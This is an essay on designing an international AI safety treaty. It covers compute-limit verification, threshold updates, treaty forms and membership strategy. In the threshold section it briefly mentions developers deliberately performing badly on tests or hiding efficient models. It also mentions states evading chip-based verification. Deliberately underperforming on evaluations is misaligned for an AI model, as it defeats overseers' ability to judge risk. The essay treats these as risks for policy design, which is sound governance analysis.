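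Disclosing interests takes little effort and loses no information. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) warns that large technology companies could gain too much influence over policy, to the point of "regulatory capture". Its list of contributors includes Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax and ZTE, so readers can take their interests into account. But disclosure has not kept companies off Codex delegations, even though Codex has published lists of participants for decades.

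An AI treaty could let companies give evidence but bar them from negotiating for a state. This would prevent the Codex practice of seating companies on delegations, but it would do little where the government is a large owner in the industry, as Japan's was in tobacco. It could also hurt small countries that have no AI specialists, unless the treaty body lent them some.

Independent assessors would probably help most, since they reduce governments' reliance on the companies. Rival developers might also expose one another's weak safety claims, as satellite operators do with technical claims, but they would share an interest in keeping the rule itself light.

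### Which duties could outsiders check?

An AI agreement would have to cover both the activities that a state declares and any that it hides. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They describe six largely independent ways to check it:

- security features inside the chips, which could log what the chips do;
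- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The last three need little new technology, but it is uncertain how well they would work against a determined state, because accomplices may stay loyal or lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the chip features and devices until much more research is done.

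Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how inspectors could check a limit on the computing power used to train a model:

1. Inspectors count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They also track new chips from the factory.
2. Each data centre keeps a register of the work its chips have done.
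3. Inspectors check the register, for example by running a sample of the work again in a facility that both sides trust.
4. They add up the chip time that remains unexplained and judge whether it would be enough for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If inspectors confirm how the centre used 20 million, 1.6 million remain unexplained. A forbidden run that needs 5 million chip-hours could not have taken place there. But four such centres would have 6.4 million unexplained hours between them, which would be enough if a developer could spread its training across them. Inspectors therefore need the total of unexplained hours for a whole country, and better methods of distributed training would force them to monitor smaller sites.

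Physical inspections could begin as soon as governments allowed them. Rerunning a developer's work is harder, because the facility must protect the developer's secrets while convincing a rival government that the result is genuine. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one kind of secure device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

| Duty | What outsiders could check with access | What is still missing |
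|---|---|---|
| Keep training below a limit | Number and location of chips; staff accounts | Reliable checks on what the chips did; detection of training spread across many sites |
| Test a model before release | Test records; repeat tests on the model | Secure proof that the tested and released models are the same; better tests |
| Report serious incidents | Reports from users and whistleblowers | A reliable way to notice incidents inside a company |
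| Follow safety limits on every copy in use | Activity in a closely watched data centre | Monitoring of all copies, including stolen ones |

An audit can show that a company ran the required tests, but it cannot show that a model is safe if the tests are poor. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing as still at an early stage. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish verifying that a developer followed a technical rule from showing that the rule reduces the danger.

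Hidden chips are already a practical problem. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips to China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing capacity. Inspectors who saw only legally imported chips would miss the smuggled ones. Chips are easier to track at the source, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026).

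Verification could also expose trade secrets or concentrate power in whoever controls the monitoring devices. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. This safeguard would matter most for devices that could also switch chips off.

### Updating a threshold without a new treaty

A fixed limit on computing power would soon become outdated, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a regular expert panel to revise the limit, and suggests lowering it when a model matches the earlier state of the art with less computing power.

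Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, and a model trained at that level scores 80 on a broad set of tests. If a later model scores 80 with a third as many operations, the limit falls to about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Halving that as a safety margin gives about 1.7 × 10²⁴.

A treaty could contain this formula, much as the Radio Regulations shrink satellite constellations automatically. Governments would not need to vote on each change, but developers would have a reason to conceal efficient models or deliberately perform badly on the tests. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy the literal wording of any condition that would loosen an agreement, regardless of the condition's purpose.

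The EU's AI Act takes another approach, letting the European Commission update thresholds without a vote of the full Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues present this as a model, but EU members have already given the Commission powers that few states would give a global body. A more plausible version would let the panel propose a new limit that binds every member that doesn't object within, say, 60 days. The health regulations already work this way, though governments had ten months to reject the latest amendments, which is a long time in AI.

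Finke's own proposal is a way to raise a limit on computing power safely. A new organisation would write the conditions under which developers could use more. If the parties could not agree on those conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. An end date makes the agreement easier to sign, but it removes the veto that normally protects an existing rule, because a state that wants to abolish the limit can refuse to extend it.

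### One rule in three designs

An AI safety agreement could require independent testers to examine any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations before its developer releases it. The rule's coverage would differ greatly under three of the legal forms from the earlier cases.

#### A framework convention with a protocol

The convention would require states to manage frontier AI risks and would set up a Conference of the Parties. A protocol would contain the testing rule and specify who may act as a tester, what access testers get and who pays.

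This design leaves room for detail. A treaty can also help a government defend its laws, and *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* gives Uruguay as an example. The same article warns that negotiations are costly, may fail and bring benefits only much later. The tobacco protocol's slow entry into force supports the last point.

Negotiators would also have to decide when the protocol should take effect. If 40 ratifications were enough, it could start without any country that hosts frontier developers. Negotiators could instead require ratification by states that host a certain share of AI computing capacity. But the United States has so much of this capacity that any threshold above 28 per cent would give it a veto.

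#### A voluntary standard with trade law behind it

A standards body would describe how to test a model, and governments could then require a certificate before anyone sold a covered model in their market. A WTO agreement on technical rules for products presumes that a national rule based on an international standard is not an unnecessary barrier to trade. Developers abroad would have to comply to keep customers in those markets, as Canadian farmers did when importers demanded pork without ractopamine.

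This could reach American companies even if the United States rejected the standard. But people mostly use AI models over the internet, and WTO law may treat this as trade in services, where international standards carry less weight. It would also not cover models that a developer uses only internally or releases only at home. As with Codex, a government might face a WTO case for a rule stricter than the standard, but not for having no testing rule.

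#### Regularly revised regulations

Under this design, a conference of all members would adopt the rule and revise its technical annex every year. Members would have to follow the rule unless they objected by a deadline. This would make updates easy and bind governments that did nothing.

Neither the WHO's power to adopt regulations nor the Radio Regulations cover AI safety, so states would have to amend an existing founding treaty or ratify a new one before they could use the quick procedure. AI safety regulations would also need to offer a benefit comparable to a protected frequency to make membership attractive. Easier access to chips or to members' markets might be one.

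#### What each design would cover

According to Epoch AI, about 72 per cent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States, 10 per cent to China and 18 per cent to the rest of the world. If the duty to test applied where developers train their models, these shares would set the upper limits on what the protocol and the regulations could cover.

| Design | China stays out | United States stays out | Both stay out |
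|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol, if every other state ratifies | 90% | 28% | 18% |
| Regulations, if no other state objects | 90% | 28% | 18% |
| Standard with trade law | Models sold in countries that require the test | The same, including American models sold there | The same, including American and Chinese models sold there |

A protocol would cover much less at first, because ratification is slow. The figures are also uncertain. In May 2025 an earlier Epoch AI dataset put China's share of the performance of large chip clusters at 15 per cent. Epoch AI's count by owner, which left out smuggled chips, gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025.

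Even if Washington refused to join, American companies would be subject to the rule at their data centres abroad, though they could avoid it by moving their largest training runs home. The trade design would close that gap for models sold abroad, so it has the widest reach of the three designs without American consent. But it would be the weakest against a dangerous model that never reaches a foreign customer.

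### Proposals for an AI treaty

Researchers have already sketched several AI agreements, often by analogy with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear precedent. One is Chips for Peace, a 2024 proposal by O'Keefe named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Another, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, revives the idea of international control that American officials considered after the Second World War.

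| Proposal | Members | Main duty | How it would hold together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke's limit on training | NATO states and China | Keep training below a limit | Mostly reputation |
| Chips for Peace | Participating states | Regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits | Members restrict chips and other inputs to outsiders |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' "pause button" | Intended to be global | Stop training above a limit | Limits built into chips; licences; export controls |
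| International control | Intended to be global | Put the most dangerous work under an international body | The body's own control of the technology |

Finke assumes that some states with weaker but significant AI capabilities stay outside an agreement between NATO and China, to see whether it could survive without them. He does not argue that NATO and China are the ideal group, and he expects the members to press the others to join because the risks would affect everyone.

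### Starting with a few powerful states

The concentration of chips in two countries is the strongest reason to start with a small agreement. The United States and China together have about 82 per cent of AI computing capacity. The other 190 or so governments could add at most 18 percentage points, and each would bring its own demands to the negotiations. Two governments can also discuss inspections and military secrets more easily than a conference of all states can.

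The five-state example from the start supports the same conclusion. When a reluctant state hosts more than about 56 per cent of an activity, a mild rule that it accepts achieves more than a strict rule without it. The United States hosts 72 per cent, so a mild testing rule that it accepted would probably achieve more than a strict one that left it out, provided that other states did not already regulate the same companies.

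Finke's survey of earlier treaties gives some support for starting with a small group of countries. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had detailed rules for verifying cuts to nuclear forces. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, several of which accuse one another of breaking it. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris climate agreement had submitted the plans due that February. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons.

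But small agreements can be fragile. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and the successor to START has expired, after Russia suspended its participation. Outsiders can also weaken a small agreement. Finke would allow a member to leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, partly because a rival outside the agreement might catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months, so a longer notice period might leave members unable to respond. Without such a rival, he would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

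### Starting with every state

Supporters of a universal start worry that states will reject rules they did not help to write. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for an international authority to control nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The World Internet Conference makes a similar case for the UN and criticises rules written by "small cliques". This argument would also suit China, which hopes for more influence in the UN than in groups led by the United States.

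Universal membership also leaves companies no country where they can escape the rules. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that a single country without rules on DNA synthesis could become a haven for companies that do not screen their orders. Havens are a smaller problem for frontier AI at present because a large training run needs more chips than most countries have. The problem will grow as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. It is also more serious for models whose weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, can be downloaded, since anyone with enough chips can run them.

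Universal negotiations can fail altogether. UN talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025 for the second time, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, however, combines broad membership with inspections. About 190 states take part, though India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. Finke notes that the members accepted an unprecedented degree of control by an international agency because they feared nuclear war. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more states from acquiring the bomb.

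An agreement can also start small and spread. Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every UN member later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Developed countries had stopped producing and using the main ozone-depleting gases by 1995, and the rest of the world followed by 2010. Cheap substitutes for the gases made the phase-out much easier, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

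AI has no obvious equivalent of a cheap substitute, unless safety research makes careful development almost as profitable as careless development. Access to chips could take the place of the trade restrictions, as in Chips for Peace, because so few companies can make chips. Hatz's review also records the objection that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a criticism long made of the nuclear regime. Much would depend on whether China was a founder. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, so restrictions would still hurt China. But if the founders used restrictions to press China to join, Beijing would have good reason to see the agreement as a continuation of American export controls.
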